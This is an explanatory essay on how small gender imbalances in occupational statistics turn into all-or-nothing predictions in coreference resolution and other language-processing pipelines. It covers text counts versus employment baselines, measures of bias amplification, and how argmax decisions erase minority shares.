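# How small gender skews in occupational statistics become all-or-nothing predictions in language processing pipelines

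## The manager example and the terms needed to follow it

Programs that process language often assign a gender to the people in a text, and many base it partly on a person's occupation. A modest gender imbalance in an occupation can then become a total one in the programs' output. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the word "manager". Women made up 38.5% of managers in the United States, but only 5.18% of the gendered mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news were female. Three programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to, tested on sentences written for the purpose, never treated a manager as a woman.

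Rudinger and colleagues' explanation is that such programs "need to make discrete choices". A program can either link the word "she" to the word "manager" or not. It cannot link them 38.5% of the way, so a difference of degree in the world may become an absolute difference in the predictions. Rudinger and colleagues conclude that systems which learn from data and work in several steps are prone to amplify bias at one step after another. They also conclude that women's share of the gender counts in text rises and falls with their share of employment across occupations, but is well below it. This second conclusion has stronger evidence because it is based on measurements across 60 occupations. The first is a plausible interpretation of three numbers, but no experiment isolates one step from the next.

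The zero is also based on very few sentences. The test had four sentences with a female pronoun for each occupation, and in two of the four for managers, the manager was the wrong answer anyway. The result illustrates a mechanism well, but it is not an estimate of how often these programs would miss a female manager in ordinary text.

### Pronouns, antecedents and links

In the sentences "The manager interviewed the applicant. She had run the department since 2009," most readers take the pronoun "she" to refer to the manager, since an applicant would hardly be running the department already. On that reading, "the manager" is the pronoun's antecedent, the earlier expression it refers back to. Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the output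 as a set of chains, one for each person or thing. In its example, a news item, "Victoria Chen", "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she" all belong to one chain.

The chains matter because other programs use them to collect facts. Suppose a program reads the two sentences above and keeps a record for each person. If the coreference step links "she" to the applicant, the program records that the applicant, rather than the manager, runs a department, and neither record shows that the link was a guess. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a question-answering system that can use the sentence "She was born in Warsaw" to answer a question about Marie Curie only if it links "She" to her. They also cite a machine translation of a Spanish newspaper article that referred to a female professor as "he". Spanish often drops the pronoun, so a translator into English has to supply one from context.

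A missing link can do as much harm as a wrong one. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) describe a program that extracts work histories from résumés and assumes that a person's pronouns never change. The program may miss jobs a candidate held before transitioning, and the candidate would have no way of knowing why the application seemed short on experience.

People make gendered errors of this kind too. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son". Most people reportedly fail to see that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The sentences in the 2018 test were much easier, and human readers almost always found the intended antecedent.

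### Pipelines, probabilities and hard decisions

A pipeline is a series of components in which each one uses the output of the one before it. A traditional coreference system is itself a pipeline. It finds expressions that might refer to someone, assigns them attributes such as number and gender, scores the possible links between them and groups the linked expressions into chains. A translator or fact extractor may then use these chains, which makes the pipeline longer. The oldest of the three systems in the 2018 test, a rule-based program from Stanford, identifies gender in its first stage, so every later rule can use it.

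All three systems also drew on the same list of nouns with gender counts, the list that gives the 5.18% figure for "manager". The step from text to prediction is therefore a pipeline in the literal sense, because the programs take numbers computed from news articles as input. The step from employment to text is less direct. It depends on reporters, editors and the choice of whom to write about, and no component takes the labour statistics as input. A skew that arises in the newsroom needs a different fix from one that arises in the software, though it is convenient to call the whole chain one pipeline.

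Inside the software, the moment that concerns the manager example is the one where a program stops weighing candidates and commits to an answer. In the neural design that Jurafsky and Martin describe in most detail, the program gives each candidate antecedent a score, and gives a score of 0 to the option that the pronoun has no antecedent at all. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(candidate) = exp(score of the candidate) / sum of exp(score) over all the options

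Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that for "she" in the sentences above, the program gives "the applicant" a score of 1.4 and "the manager" a score of 1.0. The three exponentials are about 4.06, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 52% for the applicant, 35% for the manager and 13% for no antecedent.

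The next operation is argmax, which always chooses the answer with the highest score or probability. Here it returns "the applicant". The 35% for the manager is discarded, so the next component receives the same input as it would if the applicant's probability were 99%. An answer passed on without its probabilities is called a hard decision. Some older systems instead use a threshold, accepting the nearest candidate whose probability exceeds one half, which also produces a hard decision.

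Later components usually cannot undo an earlier component's error. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) gives an example unrelated to gender, a system that classifies messages in three successive steps, each working from the previous step's predictions. On 1,321 examples, the system got all three levels right 71.7% of the time, and 19.6% of its errors began at the first step, so improving the later two steps could not have fixed them. These figures measure lost accuracy, though, and a system can lose accuracy while a skew stays the same size from beginning to end.

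Jurafsky and Martin report that coreference systems perform poorly when they filter out unlikely expressions with a hard decision at an early stage, and that modern systems train a single model to detect expressions and link them together. This removes some of the earlier hard decisions, but the last one remains because a pronoun in the finished output still has one antecedent or none.

### Three shares and a baseline

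The three figures for "manager" are percentages of three different things, and it helps to have separate names for them.

| Term | Definition | "Manager" |
|---|---|---|
| Employment share | Percentage of people working in an occupation who are women, according to labour statistics | 38.5% |
| Text share | Percentage of gendered mentions of the occupation in a body of text that are female | 5.18% |
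| Output share | Percentage of a system's gendered outputs for the occupation that are female | 0% |

Bias amplification means that the skew in a system's outputs is larger than the skew in some baseline. The term has no clear meaning until the baseline is specified, and researchers choose different ones. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners' work, uses the training data as its baseline and counts as amplification any disparity between groups that is greater in the predictions than in the labelled examples. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, uses the term for the difference between a model's pictures and the US workforce.

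How much hangs on the choice is easy to see with a formula that Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, take over from earlier work:

amplification = |output share − 50| − |baseline share − 50|

The vertical bars mean that only the distance from 50% counts, whichever side it lies on. For "manager" the output share is 0, which is 50 points from an even split. Against the employment share, which is 11.5 points from even, the amplification is 38.5 points. Against the text share, which is already 44.82 points from even, it is only 5.18. The 2018 test itself supplies another baseline, because its sentences contain "she" exactly as often as "he". A program that made no mistakes would have an output share of 50%, and measured from there the amplification is the full 50 points. So the same zero is a small amplification or an enormous one,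 and on this scale most of the distance between the workforce and the prediction already lies between the workforce and the news. (The scale does flatter the last step. Going from 5.18% to nothing costs few points, but it removes every woman who was left.)

Seshadri and colleagues show that this problem arises in practice. They compared pictures generated by the model Stable Diffusion with the captioned pictures in its training data. Engineers were female in 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the generated ones, but the two sets were not directly comparable. Training captions often state a person's gender, especially when it is the less usual one for the job, while the prompts used for generation did not. Among training pictures whose captions left gender out, engineers were 10% female, the same as in the generated pictures. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.57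 points to 4.35 when the generated pictures were compared with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts. Both averages are calculated correctly, but the smaller one is a better guide to what the model added.

Even a named baseline can average over very different jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *39 percent of managers in 2015 were women* gives a share of 39.2% for all management occupations. That is slightly above the 38.5% in the manager example, but the difference is too small to matter. Within the category, however, the share ranges from 6.7% among construction managers to 73.7% among medical and health services managers. The category also leaves out supervisors who do much the same work as their staff, though a newspaper might well call them managers. The baseline for "cleaner" has the same problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses 46% women, which averages janitors and building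 cleaners (about 29%) with maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%), so hardly any actual cleaning job is close to the baseline.

The manager example raises two questions. The first is why a minority share can become zero. Imagine a program that must name a manager's gender using only the percentage who are women. Under argmax, it would answer "man" every time, whether that percentage was the text share of 5.18% or 38.5%. A share below one half and a rule that always picks the likelier answer are therefore enough to produce the zero, even if bias doesn't grow along the way. Real coreference systems choose between antecedents and can use the rest of the sentence, so this can be only part of the explanation.

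The second question is whether skew grows from stage to stage, as Rudinger and colleagues concluded. Recent results on language models are mixed. Across 41 occupations, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that women's shares of the output were too low in male-dominated jobs and too high in female-dominated ones, as would be expected if the models exaggerate existing majorities. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that the open model OLMo 3 predicted women more often than their actual share of employment in all but the most male-dominated of 15 occupations. The gap widened with each stage of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, but carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be predicted as women. Predictions can evidently shift towards women overall while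 the ranking of occupations stays in place, so "amplification" describes this case poorly.

### What binary gender data leave out

All three shares are calculated as if everyone who is not a woman is a man, largely because US labour statistics report employment by occupation only for men and women. Gadhia and colleagues give this as their reason for using two categories, and add that they treat the statistics as a reference point, not as a target for models. The 2018 test included "they", but its comparisons with employment and text could use only "she" and "he". In a sample of research papers that mention gender, Cao and Daumé found that 17 of the 18 coreference papers for which the question arose assumed two genders.

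The output share excludes the pronoun "they". Suppose a system writes "he" for 90 managers and "she" for 10, giving an output share of 10%. If a new version writes "he" for 45, "she" for 5 and "they" for 50, the output share is still 10%, although half of the answers have changed. Some studies do count "they". The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) counted it alongside "he" and "she" for 22 language models, and found that almost all of them still favoured "she" in female-dominated occupations and "he" in male-dominated ones.

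The shares also don't distinguish a person's gender from the words a text uses for that person. Cao and Daumé insist on this distinction, since some people's pronouns change over time or with the setting, and a program that finds the right pronoun for a name has not established anyone's gender. Because employment shares are based on counts of people and text shares on counts of words, the two could differ somewhat even if newspapers covered every worker equally.

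Coreference systems usually miss pronouns other than "he", "she" and "they". Cao and Daumé ran five systems on 95 documents, many of them about non-binary people, and checked how often the systems detected each pronoun, whether or not they linked it correctly. Every system found at least 95% of the instances of "he" and "she". On average, the systems found around 90% of the instances of "they" but only about 13% of newer pronouns such as "ze" and "xey", and two systems found none of the newer ones. The programs therefore mostly fail on a person called "ze" before they get to choosing an antecedent, and none of the three shares measures that failure.

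## Employment figures compared with counts from text

The 5.18% figure for "manager" comes from a list of nouns that Bergsma and Lin (2006), in *Bootstrapping Path-Based Pronoun Resolution*, compiled from 85 gigabytes of web news collected over one year. The counts are based on a program's guesses about which pronoun referred to whom, not on human annotation, so the meaning of the 5.18% depends on how the program made those guesses.

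### How Bergsma and Lin counted pronouns

In "John needs his friend", "his" normally refers to John, but in "John needs his support" it normally refers to someone else, because people don't usually need their own support. Bergsma and Lin wanted a program to learn such differences from text alone. They used what they call a path, the chain of grammatical links that joins a noun to a pronoun. The path leaves out the two words at its ends, so "John needs his support" and "He needs their support" have the same path.

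The program first looked at paths with a pronoun at each end. It sorted pronouns into seven groups by gender, number and person, with "I", "me" and "my" in one group, for example, and "he" and "his" in another. It then gave each path p a score:

C(p) = N_same / (N_same + N_different)

N_same is the number of times the two pronouns came from the same group, and N_different is the number of times they didn't. Suppose the path in "she lost her job" appears 100 times, 90 of them with pronouns from the same group. Its score is 0.9, so the program classifies it as a path that usually joins two mentions of the same person. Sentences like "they need his support" are common, so the path through "need" and "support" gets a low score.

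Next, each time a high-scoring path joined a noun to a pronoun, the program added one to the noun's count for that pronoun's class (masculine, feminine, neutral or plural). For example, "The manager lost her job" would add one feminine count to "manager".

However, paths learned from pairs of pronouns can link a noun to the wrong pronoun. In "Company A gave its data on its website", both pronouns refer to Company A. In "Company A gave Company B's data on its website", the same path runs from "Company B" to "its", yet "its" probably refers to Company A. Bergsma and Lin therefore used the first set of counts to estimate each noun's gender, scored the paths again with a noun at one end, and repeated the count along the improved paths. The final list covers more than 3 million nouns.

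*Glen, Glenda or Glendale* (Bergsma, Lin and Goebel, 2009) includes a few rows of the text counts. "Glenda" is counted 8 times as masculine, 102 as feminine, 0 as neutral and 11 as plural. The text share uses only the masculine and feminine counts, so for "Glenda" it is 102 out of 110, or 93%.

The list became a standard resource, and Rudinger and colleagues note that the organisers of two coreference competitions distributed it in 2011 and 2012. When Bergsma and Lin removed the gender counts from their pronoun program, its accuracy on 1,291 test pronouns fell from 73.9% to 65.8%. Removing either of the other two kinds of statistics they tested lowered accuracy less. Bergsma and Lin also noticed that gender often ruled out a candidate regardless of the path between it and the pronoun.

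### Errors in the counts

The row for "wife" shows that the program made mistakes. Its counts are 83.3% feminine and 9.9% masculine, although nearly every wife in the news of the time would have been called "she". Most of the masculine counts must be pronouns that the program attached to the wrong noun, which would mean it misread about 11% of the gendered mentions of wives.

Mistakes at that rate cannot explain the figure for "manager". If the program had misclassified 11% of female managers as men and no male managers as women, the true female share would be 5.8% instead of 5.18%. For the true share to be 38.5%, the program would have had to misclassify about 87% of the women.

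Mistakes in the other direction may matter more. "Glen" has 555 masculine counts and 42 feminine ones, so 7% of its gendered counts are feminine. Some Glens are women, but if most of those 42 counts are errors, then errors alone could produce a share as high as the one for "manager". The true share of female managers in the news articles may therefore be lower than 5.18%, and the list isn't accurate enough to reliably distinguish a share of 5% from one of 1%.

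Other distortions come from what the program counted. "A manager should know his staff" adds a masculine count, though it refers to no particular man. If the writer uses "their" instead, the count goes into the plural column and is left out of the text share. An article that mentions a manager in one sentence and first calls her "she" in the next adds no count, because paths do not cross between sentences. The list also ignores capital letters, so people with the surname Baker are counted in the same row as bakers.

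Bergsma and colleagues report that a classifier using these counts assigned the right class to 91.0% of the nouns in a test set, but to only 63% of those with fewer than ten counts. Common job titles should therefore be among the more reliable rows. However, the test measured only how often the classifier correctly labeled a noun in a given document as masculine, feminine, neutral or plural, so it doesn't show that the gender percentages are right. A program can label "lawyer" correctly in most documents even if its estimate of the proportion of female lawyers is far too high or too low.

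### Text and employment across 60 occupations

Rudinger and colleagues compared the list with 2015 US employment figures for 60 occupations. The correlation was 0.67, on a scale where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight rising line and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring 0.67 gives 0.45, so differences in employment account for a little under half of the variation in text shares.

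A correlation does not measure how close the two shares are to each other. It would be a perfect 1 even if every text share were exactly half the employment share. The evidence that text under-reports women is that most of the points lie well below the line on which the two shares would be equal. For example, only 9.2% of the gendered mentions of "doctor" are female. To produce the gap for "manager", the average man in the job would need about eleven times as many gendered mentions as the average woman.

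The two sources are not fully comparable, because the news dates from 2006 at the latest and the employment figures are for 2015. The difference in dates probably explains only a small part of the gap. Women's share of US management jobs rose from 39.2% in 2015 to 41.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and if it rose at a similar pace in the decade before, the dates account for a few percentage points. English-language web news also covers countries that US employment figures leave out.

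Earlier researchers had connected text with employment using word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), the source of most of the occupations Rudinger and colleagues used, found human-like biases in embeddings made from modern text. Garg and colleagues (2018) used embeddings to track gender and ethnic stereotypes across a century of text. Both studies found that occupations with more women tend to have embeddings closer to words for women. Closeness between embeddings can rank occupations, but it is not a percentage, so only counts can show that women appear less often in text than in the workforce.

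### Who gets into the news

Employment figures count each worker once, while a newspaper can mention the same person thousands of times. In Bergsma and Lin's list, "president" is 94.1% masculine and 3.0% feminine. A few heads of state, all or nearly all of them men, could account for much of that skew, whatever the gender balance among presidents of companies and clubs.

Newspapers also write more about senior people, and fewer women hold senior jobs. Only 27.9% of US chief executives were women in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But if newspapers wrote about no managers except chief executives, and covered the men and women among them equally, women's share of mentions would still be more than five times their share in the text counts for "manager". Seniority could explain the rest of the gap only if the best-known companies had far fewer women in charge than the average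 company.

Sports managers are another possible cause, since baseball and football managers are often in the news and almost all of them are men. If every sports manager in the news was a man, and women made up 38.5% of the other managers mentioned, sports managers would have to account for about 87% of all gendered mentions of "manager" to bring women's share down to 5.18%, which is hard to believe even of web news. If women made up only 15% of the other managers mentioned, the figure would be about 65%, which is still high but less implausible.

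The row for "manager" combines every kind of manager, so it can't show whether sport explains the figure. The list also contains some longer phrases, and comparing "baseball manager" with "office manager" would be an easy first check. Even if sport explains the figure for "manager", it is a poor explanation for "doctor" or for the 60 occupations as a group.

A better-matched official category wouldn't necessarily improve the comparison. Team managers may not count as managers in the employment figures, because coaches and scouts have their own category outside management. Women made up 47.4% of that category in 2025. But most of the people in it are not the ones in the news, presumably because many of them coach children and amateurs, whom national newspapers seldom write about.

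### How people choose pronouns

Writers may also use "she" less often than their own expectations about the person's gender would predict. Researchers can test this during elections by asking people who they think will win and comparing the answers with the pronouns people use for the future winner.

For *Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events* (2020), von der Malsburg, Poppels and Levy recruited nearly 25,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign and gave each person one of three tasks. Some estimated each candidate's chances of winning. Others completed a text about the next president that began with words such as "After moving into the Oval Office, one of the first things that". The rest read a short text one word at a time while software recorded their reading speed.

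For much of the campaign, the average participant thought a woman was more likely than not to win, but participants completing the text still wrote "she" far less often than "he". As expectations of a Clinton victory grew, participants used "he" less and "they" more, but their use of "she" did not increase. The pattern held across age, gender, education and party. Some people use "he" for anyone whose gender they don't know, but von der Malsburg and colleagues judge that this habit can't plausibly explain the whole difference.

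The move to "they" directly affects the text share. If writers use "he" for someone they expect to be a man and "they" for someone they expect to be a woman, the gendered counts include only the expected men. This may have mattered less in the news that Bergsma and Lin used, because singular "they" seems to have become more common since then.

Readers showed a similar bias. They took about 300 milliseconds longer to read "she" and the four words after it than "he" and the words after it. Switching pronouns for the same president halfway through a text, from "he" to "she" or the reverse, slowed them by about as much.

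The bias depends on circumstances. Before the 2017 UK election, when the sitting prime minister, Theresa May, was the clear favourite, British participants used "she" for 25% of their pronouns, "they" for most of the rest, and "he" hardly ever. After the election, "she" rose to 47%, about level with "they".

Poppels, Boyce and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with the US vice-presidency in 2020, in *Bias against “she” pronouns can be rapidly overcome by changing event expectations*. Before the election, "she" was much rarer than "he", even though participants expected Kamala Harris to win. Within days of the result, "she" was slightly more common.

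The data on the 2024 election are the easiest to interpret because participants rated Harris and Donald Trump about equally likely to become president. *Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events* (Vigly, Boyce and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of the pronouns in the completed sentences were "they", 22% were "he" and 14% were "she". "She" made up 39% of the uses of "he" or "she", while participants' expectations would suggest about 50%.

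A preference of that strength would turn a 38.5% share of managers into a text share of about 28%, and a 27.9% share of chief executives into about 20%. These are rough extrapolations from an office that no woman has held. They probably overstate the effect on news, because the participants were writing about someone whose identity was still unknown, whereas a reporter who has interviewed a manager usually knows which pronoun to use. Even together, seniority and pronoun choice fall well short of explaining the 5.18% figure. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which managers reporters write about, and how often, though the counts provide no direct evidence of this.

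### Which employment figure to use

The employment share also depends on the year and occupational category a researcher chooses. Rudinger and colleagues give women's share of managers as 38.5%, while Zhao and colleagues, who published a similar test called WinoBias in the same year, give 43%. Both figures can be right because they come from different years and categories. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for 2015, women made up 43.6% of a broader group that combines management with business and financial occupations, more than four points above their share of management alone.

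Official statistics have no entry for "manager" alone, so a researcher has to decide which categories the word covers. The 2025 figures show how much this choice can matter.

| Word | Possible official category | Women, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | All management occupations | 41.8% |
| Manager | Managers, all other | 37.7% |
| Manager | Management, business and financial operations | 45.6% |
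| Doctor | Other physicians | 41.7% |
| Doctor | Surgeons | 25.9% |
| Teacher | Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1% |
| Teacher | Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2% |
| Teacher | Secondary school teachers | 56.5% |
| Nurse | Registered nurses | 87.3% |
| Nurse | Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 89.9% |

The 41.8% figure for all management occupations is the natural choice for "manager" in general, although it averages over very different jobs. A researcher looking for the entry closest to the bare word could easily pick "Managers, all other" instead and get a figure four percentage points lower. That category is the largest in management, with about 5.5 million of the 20.9 million workers, but it covers only the managers the Bureau has not sorted into more specific jobs.

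When several categories fit, the researcher can average them, weighting each by its number of workers. For the three kinds of schoolteacher in the table, this gives 78% women. Adding teachers in colleges and universities, who are 52.3% women, lowers the share to 73%. Some choices have little effect, including which category to use for "nurse". Similarly, adding all 3 million supervisors of retail workers, whom the Bureau leaves out of management, raises the share of women among managers only from 41.8% to 42.1%.

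The 2025 figures also average eleven months rather than twelve, because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting data in October. The Bureau warns that these figures are not strictly comparable with those for other years. It gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, such as radiologists, so some job titles have no usable baseline.

The choice of baseline doesn't change the finding that news under-reports female managers, because every reasonable baseline is many times higher than 5.18%. The choice matters much more when the difference is small. For example, Seshadri and colleagues' lower estimate of amplification in generated pictures was 4.35 points, and switching from all management occupations to "Managers, all other" changes the baseline for "manager" by 4.1 points.

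## Why choosing the likelier answer can turn a minority share into zero

If 38.5% of managers are women, a program that has to name a manager's gender from the job title alone makes the fewest mistakes by never answering "female". It is then wrong 38.5% of the time. Answering "female" for a random 38.5% of managers would reproduce the right share, but the program would be wrong 47.4% of the time. It would call a man a woman in 0.615 × 0.385, or about 23.7%, of cases, and a woman a man equally often.

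The same reasoning covers every policy in between. Let p be the share of managers who are women and q the share of cases in which the program answers "female" at random. Then

error rate = p + q × (1 − 2p)

As long as p is below one half, the term in brackets is positive, so every extra "female" answer adds to the expected errors and the best value of q is zero. If 49% of managers were women, always answering "male" would be wrong 49% of the time, while guessing "female" at random 49% of the time would be wrong 49.98% of the time. Always answering "male" would therefore improve accuracy by about one percentage point, but the program would never label a manager as female.

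Psychologists call these two policies maximising and probability matching. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, a tutorial discussed below, uses the same terms. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the example of two buttons, one that wins 70% of the time and one that wins 30%. Maximising, or always pressing the better button, wins 70% of the time, while matching, or pressing the better button 70% of the time and the other 30%, wins 58%. Some people match anyway, but tuning a program purely for accuracy favours maximising.

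Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, named the resulting skew "argmax bias". The software they studied cropped each photograph around its highest-scoring point, which could enlarge a small difference in how it scored two groups of people.

### Choosing an antecedent for "she"

In "The manager told the customer that she would replace the kettle", a coreference system must decide whether "she" refers to the manager or the customer. The share of managers who are women therefore matters only in comparison with the share of customers who are women. An early statistical system, described in *A Statistical Approach to Anaphora Resolution* by Ge, Hale and Charniak, combined several clues, including distance, gender and the surrounding words, into one probability for each candidate. It found the right antecedent 82.9% of the time.

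With two candidates, the calculation is simplest in odds. For "she",

odds of manager over customer = context odds × (female share of managers / female share of customers)

The context odds are the odds before the program accounts for the pronoun's gender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they favour the manager 3 to 1, because managers replace kettles more often than customers do, and that 30% of customers are women. For "he", the calculation uses the male shares instead of the female ones.

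| Pronoun | Odds with the text share (5.18%) | Odds with the employment share (38.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| She | 3 × 0.0518 / 0.30 = 0.52, so the customer | 3 × 0.385 / 0.30 = 3.85, so the manager |
| He | 3 × 0.9482 / 0.70 = 4.06, so the manager | 3 × 0.615 / 0.70 = 2.64, so the manager |

When the program uses the text share, it links "she" to the customer and "he" to the manager, even though only the pronoun changes between the sentences. When it uses the employment share, it links both pronouns to the manager. The program chooses the likelier answer in both cases, so the zero in this example depends on the low text share as well as on the forced choice.

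The program misses the female manager because it associates "customer" more strongly with women. If customers were also 5.18% female, the two shares would cancel out and the program would assign "she" to the manager, at odds of 3 to 1. By contrast, when a program guesses gender from the job title, any female share below one half becomes zero.

Clear enough context can still link "she" to the manager. With the text share, this happens whenever the context odds for the manager exceed 0.30 / 0.0518, or about 5.8 to 1. "He" needs odds of only 0.70 / 0.9482, or about 0.74 to 1, so it can be linked to the manager even when the context slightly favours the customer. When the context odds fall between those two values, changing the pronoun changes the answer.

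The output share is exactly zero if the context odds never reach 5.8 to 1 in the test sentences. This is plausible in the 2018 test, where the manager was the right answer in only two of the sentences with "she", but less likely in a larger and more varied collection. Suppose the context odds are 3 to 1 in nine-tenths of the sentences and 20 to 1 in the remaining tenth. The program then finds all of the male managers and a tenth of the female ones. If 38.5% of the managers are women, women make up 5.9% of the managers the program finds.

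If the system kept the probabilities instead of choosing the likelier answer, neither case would produce a zero, since odds of 0.52 still amount to a 34% chance that "she" is the manager. The exception is a noun that never occurs with a feminine pronoun in the counts, because its female share is 0 and multiplying by 0 gives 0 however clear the context is. Designers usually avoid this by adding a small amount to every count.

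### How strong the evidence has to be

Some programs have to supply a gender themselves, as when translating a Spanish sentence with no pronoun, but they can usually draw on more than the job title. The tutorial *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* gives an example in which 80% of women and 30% of men have long hair. If men and women are equally common, a person with long hair has a 72.7% probability of being a woman.

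For a manager, the starting probability is lower. Long hair multiplies the odds that the manager is a woman by 0.80 / 0.30, or 2.67. This raises a starting probability of 38.5% to 62.5%, so argmax returns "female", but it raises 5.18% to only 12.7%, so argmax returns "male".

Real evidence varies in strength, and a standard way to model it is with two overlapping bell curves. Each passage about a manager gets a score x that summarises all the hints of gender in the text. Scores for men follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and scores for women follow one with mean d. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so a larger d means clearer evidence.

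At any score x, the ratio of the women's curve to the men's is exp(dx − d²/2). If the program assumes that a share π of managers are women, then

odds of a woman = π / (1 − π) × exp(dx − d²/2)

Argmax returns "female" when these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the cut-off

x > d/2 + k/d, where k = ln((1 − π) / π)

The lower the assumed share, the larger k is and the higher the cut-off. Dividing by d means that weak evidence raises it further. If s is the true share of women, the share of "female" answers is

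output share = s × Φ(d/2 − k/d) + (1 − s) × Φ(−d/2 − k/d)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first term counts women whom the program labels correctly, and the second counts men whom it labels as women. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved an equivalent formula for a program whose assumed share is correct. To see the effect of an incorrect one, it is enough to change π and leave s alone.

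The table applies the formula with s = 38.5%. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured d for managers in the news.

| d | Accuracy if men and women were equally common | Output share, assuming 38.5% | Output share, assuming 5.18% | Accuracy, assuming 38.5% | Accuracy, assuming 5.18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 17% | about 0% | 64% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 69% | 30% | 0.3% | 71% | 62% |
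| 2 | 84% | 37% | 13% | 85% | 74% |

Even with the correct share and moderate evidence (d = 1), the program answers "female" 30% of the time instead of 38.5%. With the text share, it almost never answers "female", and at d = 0.5 the expected rate is below one in a hundred million, which is effectively zero.

At d = 0.5, replacing the correct share with the text share removes practically every woman from the output but lowers accuracy by only about two points. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might therefore not notice that the women were missing.

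The table also helps separate the two causes. If the program at d = 1 answered in proportion to its probabilities instead of using argmax, it would answer "female" 38.5% of the time with the correct share and about 7% with the text share. Argmax lowers these figures to 30% and 0.3%. Most of the loss in percentage points therefore comes from the wrong share, but argmax removes nearly all of the "female" answers that remain.

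### Single answers without the skew

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, proved more general versions of these results that don't depend on bell curves. They assume that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 30% chance are right 30% of the time. Argmax gives every case the most common label when the evidence is useless, and adds no skew when the evidence is perfect. In between, argmax can inflate a group's share by at most the error rate the program would have if it answered in proportion to its probabilities. Better evidence therefore limits the skew, but calibration alone doesn't prevent it.

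Dong and colleagues also measured the effect in a commercial file of US voters, whose vendor estimated the probability that each voter belonged to each of five racial or ethnic groups and then kept the most likely group. In North Carolina, where most voters state their race when they register, the vendor labeled 28.2% fewer voters as African American than had identified themselves that way. Dong and colleagues attribute 16.3 points of this gap to badly calibrated probabilities and 11.9 to argmax. This resembles the manager example, where a forced choice also followed a wrong starting share, although here the wrong probabilities contributed somewhat more to the error.

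Dong and colleagues show that giving each person a single label without skewing the totals can reduce accuracy very little. They chose the labels for all voters together, maximizing the expected number of correct labels while keeping the totals equal to the sums of the probabilities. Accuracy in North Carolina was 84.1%, compared with 84.4% for argmax. Drawing each label at random in proportion to its probability also matched the totals, but accuracy fell to 77.6%.

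The bell curves give a similar result. At d = 1 and with the correct share, argmax returns "female" for scores above 0.97. Lowering the cut-off to about 0.70 raises the output share to 38.5%, and accuracy falls only from 71.0% to 70.4%. The program then correctly labels 62% of the women instead of 51%, but mislabels 24% of the men instead of 17%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. A count of managers by gender would be much better, while a translator would avoid some wrong instances of "he" but add a slightly larger number of wrong instances of "she".

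This remedy works only when the evidence differs from case to case. When the job title is the only evidence, no manager looks more likely to be a woman than any other, so the program can only choose at random, and the error rate returns to 47.4%.

Matching totals to probabilities also requires the probabilities to be about right, and language models' probabilities for pronouns often aren't. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested were worse calibrated for female pronouns than for male ones. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the calibration error on one set of test sentences was 7% for male pronouns and 93% for female ones. Matching totals to these probabilities would reproduce the model's error.

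### Skews that arise in training

So far the program has weighed its evidence correctly, even when it started from the wrong share. Programs that learn from examples may also weigh some of the evidence wrongly. Leino and colleagues distinguish the skew that even the best possible classifier would have from the skew that comes from imperfect training.

Their formula describes the part of the skew that can't be removed without losing accuracy. If one class makes up 75% of cases and d is 0.5, the most accurate classifier predicts that class almost 99% of the time. Leino and colleagues found the same pattern in a real dataset on drug consumption, where the larger class made up 78% of cases and about 90% of a simple classifier's predictions. The formula would give about 94%, which is close but not exact.

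The avoidable part comes from weak features, clues that are each only slightly predictive. For example, a hundred words might each be slightly more common in passages about male managers, and only ten in passages about female ones. Many of the hundred will also appear by chance in passages about women. A well-trained model gives each weak feature very little weight. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's numbers in small steps, each of which reduces its errors on the training examples. Leino and colleagues found that it gives weak features too much weight when data are scarce. The effects of the chance appearances then add up, and the model labels too many women as men.

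This can happen even when the classes are the same size. In one test, artificial data was split evenly between two classes, but nearly all of its 1,000 weak features pointed to the same class. The model chose that class about 74% of the time. In a prostate cancer dataset, the larger class made up 51% of cases but about 98% of predictions. When Leino and colleagues removed the weak features, its share of predictions fell to 61% and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. A near-total skew of this kind is a mistake, and correcting it does not reduce accuracy.

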